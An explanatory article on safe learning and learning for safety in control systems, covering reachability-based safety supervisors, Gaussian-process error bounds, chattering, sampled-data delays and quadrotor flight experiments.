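# Safe learning and learning for safety: combining online learning with guaranteed safety in dynamical systems

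## How does learning safely differ from learning for safety?

A robot, drone or self-driving car can learn a task by trying actions and keeping what works. A bad attempt is harmless in simulation, but on real hardware it can wreck the machine or injure someone. The risk is especially high early in training, when the learning program has little experience. Control engineers address this in two ways. *Safe learning* restricts the learner's actions so that the system stays within its safety constraints throughout training. *Learning for safety* uses data from the system to revise the model, bounds or certificate on which its safety analysis rests. (A certificate is a mathematical object, usually a function, whose properties prove that the system stays within its safety constraints.) Many systems do both, which is one reason the two terms get confused.

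### Systems, policies and trial and error

Both start from a dynamical system, which is anything whose condition changes over time according to some rule. The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system now. For a car heading towards a wall, distance and speed will do. The *action* is the input the controller chooses, such as how hard to brake. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the rule as

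xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where x is the state at step k, u is the action, and w covers the disturbances that the controller does not choose. A *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action. An engineer may have written it down as a formula, or it may be a neural network whose numbers a training program adjusts.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The program applies an action, observes the next state and receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds it adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. At first it has no information about which actions lead to high reward, so it has to try some that look bad. In a teaching example from Schoellig and colleagues, a program learns to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, and it occasionally ignores its current policy and picks a push at random.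 Performance during training is erratic and can get worse for a while. Schoellig and colleagues judge that the methods best suited to control need very little prior knowledge but enormous amounts of data, and that they offer no safety guarantee. A designer can add a penalty for crashing, but a program with no model of the system mostly has to crash before the penalty has any effect.

### Why avoiding a crash now is not enough

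The *constraint set* is the set of states a designer allows, such as every position short of a wall or every altitude between floor and ceiling. Forbidding any action that would take the system out of this set at the next instant is not enough to keep it safe, because the system can still enter an allowed state from which it can no longer avoid leaving the set. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car doing 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. With brakes that slow it by 6 m/s every second, it would need about 41 metres. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has stumbled past recovery but is not yet on the ground. In such states, the rule eventually leaves the system with no permitted action, a problem that *Safe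 Value Functions* (2021) states in general form.

A designer needs the *safe set*, the states from which some policy can keep the system in the constraint set forever despite the assumed model error. It is usually smaller than the constraint set because of the machine's limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the constraint set as the states that would be safe if the controller had no limitations. For example, the two sets would be the same if the car had infinitely strong brakes.

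Terminology varies between papers. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* calls every state that has not failed "safe", and calls the states in this report's safe set "viable". *Safe Value Functions* calls this set the "viability kernel".

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system, under a suitable policy, never leaves once inside. The states in which the car stands still form an invariant set, because the brake can stay on, but a learner confined to them could not learn to drive. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, define the safe set as the largest invariant set that fits inside the constraint set, given the assumed error. A continuously moving system can leave this set only by crossing its edge, so the safe policy needs to intervene only there, and the learner can act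 freely in the interior.

### A car that has to stop

No model of a machine is exact, so Fisac and colleagues split the motion into a known part and an unknown *model error*, the difference between the system's actual motion and the model's prediction. This error can vary from state to state, and they assume it lies within a range called the *error bound*.

If a car's model predicts that full braking slows it at 6 m/s², with an error bound of 1.5 m/s², the true deceleration could be as low as 4.5 m/s². Stopping distance is speed squared over twice the deceleration, so from 10 m/s the car needs at most 100/(2 × 4.5) = 11.1 m. The safe set is every state in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/9. At 10 m/s, the car is inside this set when the wall is 12 m away but outside it when the wall is 10 m away, even though the model's central estimate of the stopping distance is only 8.3 m.

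Suppose engineers log some braking runs, and the data justify narrowing the bound to 0.5. The worst-case deceleration becomes 5.5 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to 9.1 m. The car with 10 m to go is now in the safe set, although the car itself has not changed. If the narrower bound is right, the old one excluded states that were in fact safe. This is called *conservatism*, and it reduces the stretch of road the learner may use.

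But suppose the true shortfall is 2, so the car slows at only 4 m/s² and needs 12.5 m to stop. Then the first guarantee was already false, because a driver who braked 11.1 m from the wall, as the analysis allowed, would hit it at about 3.3 m/s. Under the narrowed bound, a driver who braked at 9.1 m would hit it at 5.2 m/s. Both distances were calculated correctly, but from bounds that were wrong. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, describes this dilemma in its abstract. Too much constraint hurts performance, while less conservative constraints learned from data may fail to preserve safety if they are inaccurate.

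Suppose a learning program drives the car and is rewarded for reaching a parking spot near the wall quickly. In safe learning, a fixed rule applies full brakes whenever the distance to the wall falls to v²/9, whatever action the program proposes. Learning for safety uses data to change the 9, raising it to 11 when the data justify a bound of 0.5 on the braking shortfall, or lowering it to 8 when they reveal a shortfall of 2.

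### From measurements to a bound

Getting from a few braking runs to a new error bound takes statistics, and a common tool is the *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from data and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The user supplies a starting guess, a starting uncertainty and a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points go together. A measurement then pulls the prediction towards what was observed and shrinks the uncertainty at related points, while unrelated points stay as they were. For a starting guess of zero and a single measurement y, the prediction at some other point is

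mean = c·y / (s² + n²), variance = s² − c² / (s² + n²)

where s is the starting standard deviation, n the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and c the covariance that the kernel assigns to the two points.

In the car example, suppose the braking error can differ between stretches of road and s is 0.5, so that three standard deviations give the original bound of 1.5. If one test on one stretch shows a shortfall of 0.2, with noise of 0.1, the estimate there becomes 0.19 plus or minus 0.29. The worst case is then just under 0.5, and the car needs 9.1 m to stop. On a neighbouring stretch, where the kernel gives a correlation of 0.5 with the tested one, the worst case only drops to 1.4 and the car needs 10.9 m. On a stretch with no correlation, it still needs 11.1 m.

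Fisac and colleagues build their bounds this way, using the gap between observed and predicted motion as the measurement. The bounds depend on the choice of kernel. If the neighbouring stretch is icy, the formula can't reflect that until somebody brakes there, and Schoellig and colleagues show with a simulated terrain profile that a badly chosen kernel gives predictions that are both biased and overconfident.

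### Two questions, four cases

Two questions sort most of the methods. Does anything restrict the learner while it trains? And do data change the safety analysis?

| | Safety analysis stays fixed | Data revise the safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing restricts the learner** | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Learning for safety alone |
| **A restriction holds throughout training** | Safe learning alone | Both together |

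Ordinary reinforcement learning on real machines has depended on limiting the harm from failure. Fisac and colleagues cite a helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over, a car that learned to slide on an empty test track, and a quadrotor inside a safety net. These measures mostly worked, but they do not carry over to a drone in a warehouse, and handing control to a pilot is itself a known cause of accidents.

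The standard approach to safe learning alone is to compute a safe set in advance and add a *safety filter*, which passes proposed actions it classifies as safe and changes or replaces the others. Schoellig and colleagues did this with their cart and pole, confining the cart to positions between −1 and 2.4 throughout training. The cart stayed within its limits, and the program reached high rewards with fewer interactions than it needed without the filter. So a restriction does not always slow learning, though this result comes from a single textbook system.

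A predictive control method by Aswani and co-workers is harder to classify. As Fisac and colleagues describe it, the method learns the system's dynamics to improve performance but enforces the constraints on a nominal model fixed in advance. It counts only as safe learning, because a method learns for safety only if its safety analysis uses what was learned.

Learning for safety can also happen when there is no other learning process to keep safe. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) starts from a controller that has finished training. When new unsafe states turn up after deployment, the method repairs the certificate only in the affected region and changes the policy only if safety requires it. This is a borderline case of the definition because the method responds to a change in the unsafe states rather than a measurement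 of how the system moves. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) fits the definition more clearly. It keeps a set of candidate values for the system's unknown parameters and uses each measurement to rule some out. The candidate set can only shrink, so the error bound never rises and the certified safe set can only expand. In the car example, the 9 could become 11 but never 8. This property is useful provided the true value was among the initial candidates.

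Akametalu and colleagues, and later Fisac and colleagues, combine learning safely with learning for safety: a learner trains inside a safe set, which is updated using the data it collects. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, also start with a conservative set and update it as information about the robot comes in. Their unknowns are properties such as mass and inertia, which matter when a robot arm picks up something heavy. They tested the idea only in simulation.

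Papers use "safe learning" and "learning for safety" inconsistently, so a paper's title is a poor guide to which problem it solves. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) sorts earlier work into "safe (machine) learning", "learning for safety" and combinations of the two. It does not claim to have coined either phrase, and it uses them loosely, also calling its own combined system a "safe-learning framework". In *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025), "safe learning for dynamics" means fitting models that do not behave in unstable or physically unrealistic ways, which need not involve a moving machine.

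### The circle between safety and data

When a system does both, each depends on the other, because safety limits which data the system can gather, and the data determine which states can be called safe. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) explains that constraints reduce an algorithm's ability to explore, because it must take actions already known to be safe. Fisac and colleagues argue that a bound fixed in advance is either so wide that it severely restricts the learner or so narrow that it may be false, and that only data from the real system can improve on it. They call it perhaps the most important insight of their work that "the relation between safety and learning is reciprocal".

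In a good case, the car brakes on road where it has room to spare, and the error bound tightens there and somewhat on the neighbouring stretch. More states then become available, and the next tests can go a little further. But learning can also fail to start. If the error bound is 6, the worst-case deceleration is zero, so the car has a safety guarantee only when it is standing still, and a car that may not move never produces a braking measurement. The learner therefore needs some outside knowledge before the first trial, and the amount determines how much room it has at the start.

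### Three strengths of guarantee

Safety also varies widely in strength, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels.

At the weakest level, the method only discourages violations. The designer either lets the system break a constraint and adds a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, or caps the expected total of violations over a whole run. A car penalized for touching the wall will touch it less. This approach can work well when a planner has a good model. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems (the mathematically well-behaved kind), a heavy enough penalty gives the same answer as a hard constraint whenever the hard constraint is feasible. A reinforcement learner doesn't get this benefit early in training. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that methods of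 this type typically give their assurance only after training has converged, either in the limit or on average. By the definition used here, they are not safe learning, although many papers call them that.

The middle level requires constraints to be satisfied with a stated probability. Brunke and colleagues apply this probability to each constraint at each time step, which is a much weaker guarantee than the same probability for a whole stretch of motion. If a car had a 99.7% chance of staying safe at every step, and the steps were independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of completing a thousand steps without a violation. The true chance should be higher because real steps are not independent, and a bound that holds now will probably hold a moment later. Schoellig and colleagues give a version of the constraint that applies the probability to the whole stretch.

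At the strongest level, the constraints hold at every time step, with no probability attached. The guarantee v²/9 is of this kind, but it covers only errors within the assumed bound of 1.5, so it did not cover the car whose brakes fell short by 2. When the bound comes from a Gaussian process, as it does for Fisac and colleagues, the worst-case calculation holds only at the confidence level of that bound, and the guarantee for the real machine drops to the middle level.

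## How can a supervisor keep an untrained learner safe?

The rule that stopped the car at v²/9 is a simple example of a supervisor, a second controller that monitors the state and overrides the learner when necessary. School physics was enough to find that rule because braking is the only sensible defence for a car heading straight for a wall. For a quadrotor, or a car that can also steer, an engineer has to compute which states are safe and which action to take at the edge of that safe set. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a general method for computing both.

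### A game against the model error

The method treats safety as a game between two players. One chooses the actions and tries to keep the system in the constraint set. The other chooses the model error, within the error bound, and tries to force the system out. Fisac and colleagues model the real error as a fixed but unknown function of the state, not as an opponent. But a controller that can keep the system in the constraint set under the worst error within the bound can also do so under any other error within it.

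The designer scores the game using a margin function l(x) that is nonnegative inside the constraint set and negative outside it. For the car, l(x) can be the distance to the wall. The score of a run is the lowest margin it reaches, so a single moment of violation makes the score negative. The *safety value function* V(x) is the score from state x when both players play perfectly, that is, under the best control and the worst assumed error.

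*CrossSafe* (2026) gives the discrete-time equation for V when the model is exact. With the worst-case error added, it reads

V(x) = min { l(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

where u is the action, d the model error and f(x, u, d) the next state. The value is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the best value the controller can be sure of one step later.

Because V appears on both sides, a computer solves for it iteratively, starting with V = l and applying the right-hand side to every state until the values stop changing. Each pass accounts for one more time step. For example, suppose the car is travelling at 9 m/s, 8 m from the wall, and receives a brake command once a second. In the worst case, full braking slows it to 4.5 m/s over 6.75 m in the first second and stops it over another 2.25 m in the next. The value for this state starts at the current margin, 8. The first pass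 lowers it to 1.25, the second lowers it to −1, and later passes don't change it. So no action is guaranteed to save the car, even though it still has 8 m of clear road. With 10 m of road, the value would settle at 1.

The safe set is the region where V is nonnegative. If V(x) is nonnegative, both numbers inside the outer minimum are nonnegative too. The system is therefore in the constraint set now, and some action keeps the next state's value nonnegative whatever the error is. The same argument applies at the next state and every state after it. If V(x) is negative, the worst error can cause a violation at some point even under the best control.

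Physical systems move continuously, and for them the equation becomes

0 = min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) }

where f is now the rate at which the state changes and ∇V is the gradient of V, so that their product is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Either the closest approach is happening now and V equals the margin, or it lies ahead and V stays constant while both players play perfectly. A solver works backwards from the end of a time horizon, where V = l. As the horizon grows, V stops depending on time inside the safe set. Solvers usually do this on a grid of states, and the work grows steeply with the number of state variables.

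For the car, the solution is V = distance − v²/9, the gap left after a worst-case stop. At 10 m/s, V is 0.9 m when the wall is 12 m away and −1.1 m when the wall is 10 m away.

### The supervisor's rule

The value function also supplies the safe action, which is the one that raises V fastest (or lowers it least) against the worst error:

safe action = argmax_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d)

For the car, this is full braking. V stays constant during the stop if the brakes are as weak as the bound allows, and rises if they are any stronger.

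The supervisor then lets the system execute whatever the learner proposes while V(x) > 0, and switches it to the safe action once V(x) reaches zero. V is zero at the edge of the safe set, where the safe action stops it from falling further. Control engineers call this rule *least-restrictive* because it overrides the learner only at the edge.

Fisac and colleagues point out that the proof would also hold if the supervisor replaced the learner's action with the nearest one that keeps V from falling. They prefer the action with the largest predicted rise in V, because it builds up some margin in case the model is wrong.

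This argument does not depend on how the learner works. The proof uses V, the safe action and the error bound, and the learner's policy matters only where every action is acceptable. The policy could be a neural network or a random number generator. It could change during a run, and it need not converge. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a discrete-time version of this result for any sequence of policies from any reinforcement learning algorithm. The proof assumes that every training run starts inside the safe set and that the filter is correct. The filter in that paper also checks the proposed action itself and overrides it only if the action could take the system out of the safe set. An engineer can compute such a filter once and reuse it for many tasks, as long as the machine and its constraints stay the same.

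### From the first supervisors to a quadrotor in free fall

Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, used a reachability supervisor around a program that learned to control the altitude of a real quadrotor. The learned controller outperformed the one they had tuned by hand. They called the general scheme Guaranteed Safe Online Learning via Reachability, and this version also learned its error bound during operation. Gillula (2013), in *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes two other tests, one on a simulated inverted pendulum and one on a real quadrotor that had to keep a moving ground vehicle in view while it learned a model of the vehicle's motion. In the tracking task, violating the constraint meant losing sight of the vehicle, which shows how freely a designer can choose the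 constraint set.

In 2014 Akametalu and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn the error bound. They also changed the rule so that the supervisor takes over at a higher value of V once measured errors approach or exceed the bound. They noted that under the original rule, the learner gets no information about where the unsafe regions are, so it may keep steering into them. Fisac and colleagues brought this line of work together and added new flights. The first tested the original rule with a fixed error bound.

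The flights took place on STARMAC, the Stanford–Berkeley Testbed of Autonomous Rotorcraft for Multi-Agent Control. The first used a Pelican, a quadrotor made by Ascending Technologies. A motion capture system measured its state, and an on-board controller handled lateral stability, so the program had to learn only vertical flight. The learning and safety programs ran on a laptop that communicated wirelessly with the vehicle.

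The model for the safety analysis was about as simple as a flight model can be:

vertical acceleration = k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8 + d(x)

Here u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1, and d(x) stands for every force the model leaves out. The team found the constants k_T and k_0 by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale and measuring how much the reading dropped. They assumed d lay within ±1.5 m/s² in every state. The constraint set ran from the floor at 0 m to the ceiling at 2.8 m. The team computed V and the safe action before the flight and stored them in tables, so the supervisor only had to look them up during flight.

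The task was to alternate aggressively between hovering at 1.5 m, near the middle of the room, and at 0.1 m, just above the floor. The learner's policy computed a thrust command as a weighted sum of measurements such as height error and velocity. A policy gradient algorithm repeatedly adjusted the weights in the direction that should improve performance. The team started the vehicle in mid-air with every weight at zero, so the policy initially commanded zero thrust.

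The quadrotor went into free fall. When it reached the edge of the safe set, the supervisor took over and commanded full thrust (u = 1), and the vehicle slowed and hovered a little above the ground. As a made-up example, suppose the model predicts that full thrust gives a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s², and the bound therefore guarantees at least 3.5 m/s². A vehicle dropped from 1.5 m would then fall only 40 cm before the override, which would come at a height of 1.1 m and a speed of 2.8 m/s.

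For the next several seconds the supervisor intervened repeatedly. When the override pushed the vehicle back into the interior, the learner briefly took control, but at first it achieved little. At about 40 seconds it climbed towards the reference height and kept control for longer, which sped up learning. By about 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly tracking the reference, and the supervisor stepped in only during the steep descents.

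Fisac and colleagues find it remarkable that the system reached competent performance from such a poor start and stayed safe throughout, though they do not present the tracking itself as impressive. The initial policy switched off the quadrotor's motors, and it is hard to think of a worse one, so the flight is good evidence that the supervisor does not depend on a competent learner. However, this was a single flight with one direction of motion to control, and it did not test what happens when the error bound is wrong.

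### Chattering at the boundary

The repeated switching near the ground, called *chattering*, follows directly from the rule. Full thrust pushes V just above zero, the supervisor returns control, the untrained policy lets the vehicle drop, and V falls back to zero. The safe action makes the chattering rougher because the action that raises V fastest is often extreme, such as full thrust or full braking. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that this jitter is often undesirable on real machines.

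Their remedy is to compute every action that preserves safety in a given state, rather than just the best one. A designer can then choose how to replace the learner's proposed action with one from that set. They build three filters this way, the basic switching rule and two smoother ones, which balance performance, computing time and smoothness differently. They test the filters in simulated navigation and rocket landing, and on a wheeled robot.

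Another remedy is to intervene gradually before the system reaches the boundary. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a modified value function that lets the safety margin shrink while the system is far from the boundary, much as barrier functions do. Suppose a filter for the car lets V fall by at most V metres per second, so the permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks. A car coasting at 10 m/s loses 10 m of margin every second, so the filter starts to brake when V reaches 10, at 21.1 m from the wall. Under the basic rule, the car brakes fully at 11.1 m. The gradual filter gives a smoother ride but leaves the learner less freedom on those 10 m of road, although every state there is safe.

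*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) makes this trade-off adjustable. It describes a smooth filter that steers the task policy as little as safety requires, with a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressively the filter overrides the policy near the boundary. The right amount of smoothness depends on the machine, because a quadrotor motor tolerates sudden commands better than a passenger does.

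### Overrides that come too late

The proof of the basic rule assumes that the supervisor can switch at the exact moment V reaches zero. A real controller reads the state and issues a command only at fixed intervals, and the last command stays in effect between them. *Ensuring Safety for Sampled Data Systems* warns that a continuous-time analysis may not account for this.

When the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 11.2 m from the wall, V is slightly positive, so the learner is allowed to coast. If the next check comes 0.2 seconds later, the car is 9.2 m from the wall and V is −1.9. The supervisor then brakes fully, but the delay has left the car about 2 m too close to stop before the wall.

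Engineers often handle this by adding a hand-tuned safety margin. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) calculates the margin instead. The supervisor takes over in every state from which the worst possible learner action and model error could bring the system into the unsafe region within one control interval. If the car's learner can accelerate at 3 m/s² and the error can add another 1.5 m/s², the takeover distance at 10 m/s rises from 11.1 m to 15.3 m.

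Borquez tested this on a simulated car that moved at 0.3 m/s through an enclosure with four round obstacles. The car's controller was designed to ignore the obstacles. Borquez ran each setting 100 times.

| Time between commands | Safe runs, basic rule | Safe runs, earlier activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 67 |
| 0.2 s | 5 | 82 |
| 0.3 s | 6 | 85 |
| 0.4 s | 6 | 86 |

The basic rule's failure figures look high for a method with a safety proof, especially since the simulated car matched its model exactly, but the violations were small. At 0.1 seconds, the median failed run under this rule cut 16 mm into the obstacle zone, less than the 20 mm spacing of the grid used to store the value function. The grid may therefore explain some of the failures.

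Activating the supervisor earlier helps a great deal but does not restore the guarantee. The supervisor then starts in time, but its safe action comes from an analysis that assumes the action can be corrected continuously, whereas the simulated car had to hold each command for a full interval. Borquez acknowledges that this gap remains and suggests computing safe sets directly in discrete time.

### Data from actions the learner did not choose

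Overrides also limit what the learner can learn. The algorithm in the first flight was *on-policy*, meaning that it improves a policy using the results of that policy's own actions. While the supervisor held the thrust at maximum, the measurements didn't show how the learner's commands would have worked. Fisac and colleagues say this slowed the learning. A bad policy also triggers more overrides, which leave less useful data for improving it.

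Akametalu and colleagues had already proposed giving the learner a reason to stay away from the boundary. If the supervisor takes over at V = 0, the learner's cost changes from C(x, u) to

C(x, u) − γ log V(x)

where γ is a small weight. Far inside the safe set the extra term hardly varies, but it grows without limit as V approaches zero. They tested it on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pole without leaving a track one metre long. In a 100-second run with the extra term, the program learned the task faster and the supervisor intervened less. This was one simulated comparison, and the method gives up some generality, because the designer now has to modify the learner.

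Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct the update instead. They study walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over outside a region set by the designer. An ordinary on-policy update treats the whole run as the learner's work, which biases it towards the recovery controller's behaviour. Their corrected gradient is

∇J = E [ R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed only over steps where the learner acted

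where J is the expected total reward with the recovery controller in place, R is the total reward of a run, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the policy assigned to the action it took. Changing the policy's parameters does not change what the recovery controller does in a given state, so the steps under its control drop out of the sum. Their consequences still count, because R covers the whole run.

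In simulation, the full method had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, on three robots. Those ratios are weak evidence for the effect of the corrected gradient, because standard PPO had no recovery controller. A better test is the comparison on the four-legged Ant robot, where the full method reached the target reward in all ten runs and a version that left the recovery steps in the update reached it in two.

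These robots still fell. The safe region was a hand-set limit on height and tilt rather than a computed safe set, and on Ant 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall. So this is not safe learning as defined here, though the correction could also help a learner whose supervisor guarantees safety.

### Whether supervision limits the final policy

Oh and colleagues prove that a supervisor that slows learning need not leave the learner with a worse policy in the end. They consider a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the system out of the largest possible safe set and passes every other action unchanged. To the learner, the filter is part of the environment. A policy that is optimal in that environment gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never violates the constraints, provided the same filter stays in place after training.

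They also trained a simulated car on two tasks, with five runs of each method per task. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. Training with this filter produced no violations, and the final policies did as well as or better than those trained without a filter. On the task that rewarded fast circling inside a square wall, learning was also much quicker, because the filter removed attempts that would have ended at the wall. The gain in speed was smaller on the task of driving to a goal, since the shortest route often avoided the obstacles. The theorem covers only the final result, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning as an open question.

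The assumption of a perfect filter is demanding, and a wide error bound is enough to violate it. In the first quadrotor flight, the supervisor was still interrupting steep descents after a minute of learning, because with an error of up to 1.5 m/s² it could not rule out hitting the floor. If the true error was smaller, some of those descents were safe, but the supervisor would have kept interrupting them however long the learner trained.

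## How is the safe set revised as data arrive?

In the first quadrotor flight, the error bound stayed at ±1.5 m/s² in every state, regardless of the data collected. For a second flight, Fisac and colleagues had the program measure the error in the air, replace the bound with one learned from the measurements, and recompute the safe set. Because a bound learned from a few seconds of flight can be wrong, they added a check that runs between recomputations and overrides the learner when new measurements cast doubt on the bound.

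### From flight data to a new safe set

The update starts with a subtraction. The program estimates the vehicle's actual acceleration, for example from successive velocity readings, and subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts for the current thrust command u:

measured error = measured acceleration − (k_T·u + k_0 − 9.8)

If the model predicts an upward acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and the vehicle accelerates at only 0.1 m/s², the measured error is −0.4 m/s². The program stores this error with the height and velocity at which it occurred.

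It then fits a Gaussian process to the stored measurements. The starting guess is an error of zero everywhere, and the kernel is

k = s² · exp( −(Δh)²/2a² − (Δv)²/2b² )

where Δh and Δv are the differences in height and velocity between two states, s is the starting standard deviation, and a and b set how far the influence of a measurement reaches. With a = 0.5 m, the errors at two heights half a metre apart have a correlation of 0.61, while at heights 1.4 m apart it is only 0.02. The program chooses s, a, b and the noise level itself, by finding the values that make the measurements most probable, and it chooses them afresh for each new batch of data.

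The fitted process gives a mean and a standard deviation for the error in every state. The new error bound is the 95% interval:

error bound at x = mean(x) ± 1.96 · standard deviation(x)

When the unknown error has several components, each gets its own interval, and the multiplier has to increase so that all the intervals contain their true values at the same time with 95% probability. For two components, the multiplier is 2.24.

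Using only the mean, without the interval, is simpler but dangerous. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) tests a related method that learns unknown parameters of the dynamics from data. On a system with two state variables, the computed safe sets lay inside the true one, but without the uncertainty term the method could label unsafe states as safe.

Finally, the program solves the reachability equation again with the new bound, and the supervisor switches to the new tables of V and safe actions mid-flight. For the quadrotor, the whole update took about two seconds. For other systems, it can take minutes or require a computer on the ground. The supervisor has to use the old tables until the update finishes.

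### Why the new set can grow or shrink

The safe set depends on the ends of the interval. An update usually narrows the interval but also moves its centre, so the safe set does not always grow as data arrive.

In the made-up figures from the first flight, the predicted upward acceleration at full thrust is 5 m/s² and the guaranteed acceleration is 3.5 m/s², so a vehicle falling at 2.8 m/s needs 1.12 m to stop. If a first batch of data gives an interval from −0.5 to 0.3, the guaranteed acceleration rises to 4.5 m/s², the stopping distance falls to 0.87 m, and the safe set grows. If a second batch then moves the interval to between −1.1 and −0.1, the guaranteed acceleration drops to 3.9 m/s², the stopping distance rises to 1.0 m, and the safe set shrinks, though it stays larger than the original.

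If the true error was −0.8 all along, the first update was a mistake. The vehicle needs 0.93 m to stop, and a supervisor that intervened only at 0.87 m would let it hit the floor at about 0.7 m/s.

The set can grow in one place and shrink in another. If the vehicle is lighter than the engineers assumed, the interval might run from 0.8 to 1.8, so the vehicle always accelerates upwards more than predicted. That helps it stop above the floor, so more of the low, fast-falling states become safe. Near the ceiling, the worst case rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so some fast-climbing states are no longer safe.

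A small batch of data is especially risky because the program also uses it to estimate the length scale a, which determines how quickly the correlation between heights falls with distance. Suppose the vehicle has flown for ten seconds, only near 1.5 m, and the task requires it to descend to 0.1 m. Those data cannot show whether a is 0.5 m or 2 m. With a = 0.5 m, the measurements hardly affect the interval at 0.1 m. With a = 2 m, the correlation between the two heights is 0.78, and precise measurements at 1.5 m narrow the interval at 0.1 m by 38%.

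Earlier work with reachability supervisors required each successive estimate of the safe set to lie inside the true safe set. Akametalu and colleagues argue that this assumption often fails in practice. They describe Gillula and Tomlin's approach as starting from a conservative bound and inferring less conservative ones, so that the safe set gradually grows. They object that it had no principled way to handle outliers, measurement noise, or states between and beyond the measured ones. Their own method allows the estimated set to be too large for a while, as long as the error is detected in time.

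### A check between recomputations

*A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Akametalu, 2018) uses the same measurements in two ways. It tests the current model against each measurement as it arrives, and once there are enough for a batch, it builds a new model from them.

The test in the 2018 thesis and in the work of Fisac and colleagues relies on a probability called the *local safety confidence*:

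λ(x) = P( the error at x lies within the error bound at x, given all data so far )

The formula uses the supervisor's current bound, which was computed from old data, but the probability also takes into account everything measured since. Immediately after an update, λ is 95% in every state because the program chose the interval to give that value, but λ can change as new measurements arrive. In the example above, the first interval ran from −0.5 to 0.3, with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. If new measurements move the mean to −0.4, λ falls to 69%, and at −0.8 it falls to 7%.

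The supervisor now leaves the learner in control only while V(x) is positive and λ(x) is above a threshold set by the designer. If either condition fails, the supervisor applies the safe action. The learner regains control when both conditions hold again. This can happen because the vehicle has moved to a region where the model fits better or because further data have restored confidence.

If λ is 80% in some state, there is at least an 80% chance that the safe action will keep V from falling at that moment. The real chance is usually higher, because an error outside the bound is not always harmful. For example, an unexpected upward push helps a vehicle near the floor.

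The word "moment" matters here. Fisac and colleagues show how long a correct bound is sure to stay correct as the system moves:

guaranteed time = distance of the error from the edge of the bound / ((L₁ + L₂) · C)

L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the error and the bound can change with the state, and C limits how fast the state can change. If the error is 0.3 m/s² inside the bound, L₁ and L₂ are both 0.5 and C is 3, the bound holds for at least 0.1 seconds. That is long enough for three commands from a controller running at 30 Hz, the rate Akametalu and colleagues used for altitude control, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of a descent.

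Two shortcuts keep the test fast. Between updates, the program does not refit the kernel, so a surprising measurement shifts the mean but does not widen the interval around it. In the flights, the program also ignored the small drop in the standard deviation that new data cause. The second shortcut makes the supervisor more cautious if the threshold is at least 50%, because λ can exceed 50% only when the mean lies inside the bound, and a larger standard deviation then lowers λ.

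The designer therefore has to set both the probability for the interval and the threshold for an override. Raising the probability widens the bound and shrinks the safe set, possibly until it is empty, while lowering it enlarges the set but makes new data more likely to show that the set is wrong. With a threshold close to 95%, small deviations trigger an override, while a low threshold lets the vehicle go further into a region where the bound may be false.

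### One correct surface is enough

The standard safety proof requires the error bound to be right in every state, or at least throughout the constraint set. Akametalu and colleagues proved that it is enough for the bound to be right at every state on a single *level surface* of V, the set of states where V = α, for some α ≥ 0. The region where V is at least α is then an invariant set under the safe action.

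The argument is the same as for the edge of the safe set, the surface V = 0. The system can reach lower values of V only by crossing the surface, where the safe action stops it. Errors in other states don't affect this. A system currently at V(x) is safe if the safe action stops it at one or more of the infinitely many level surfaces between 0 and V(x).

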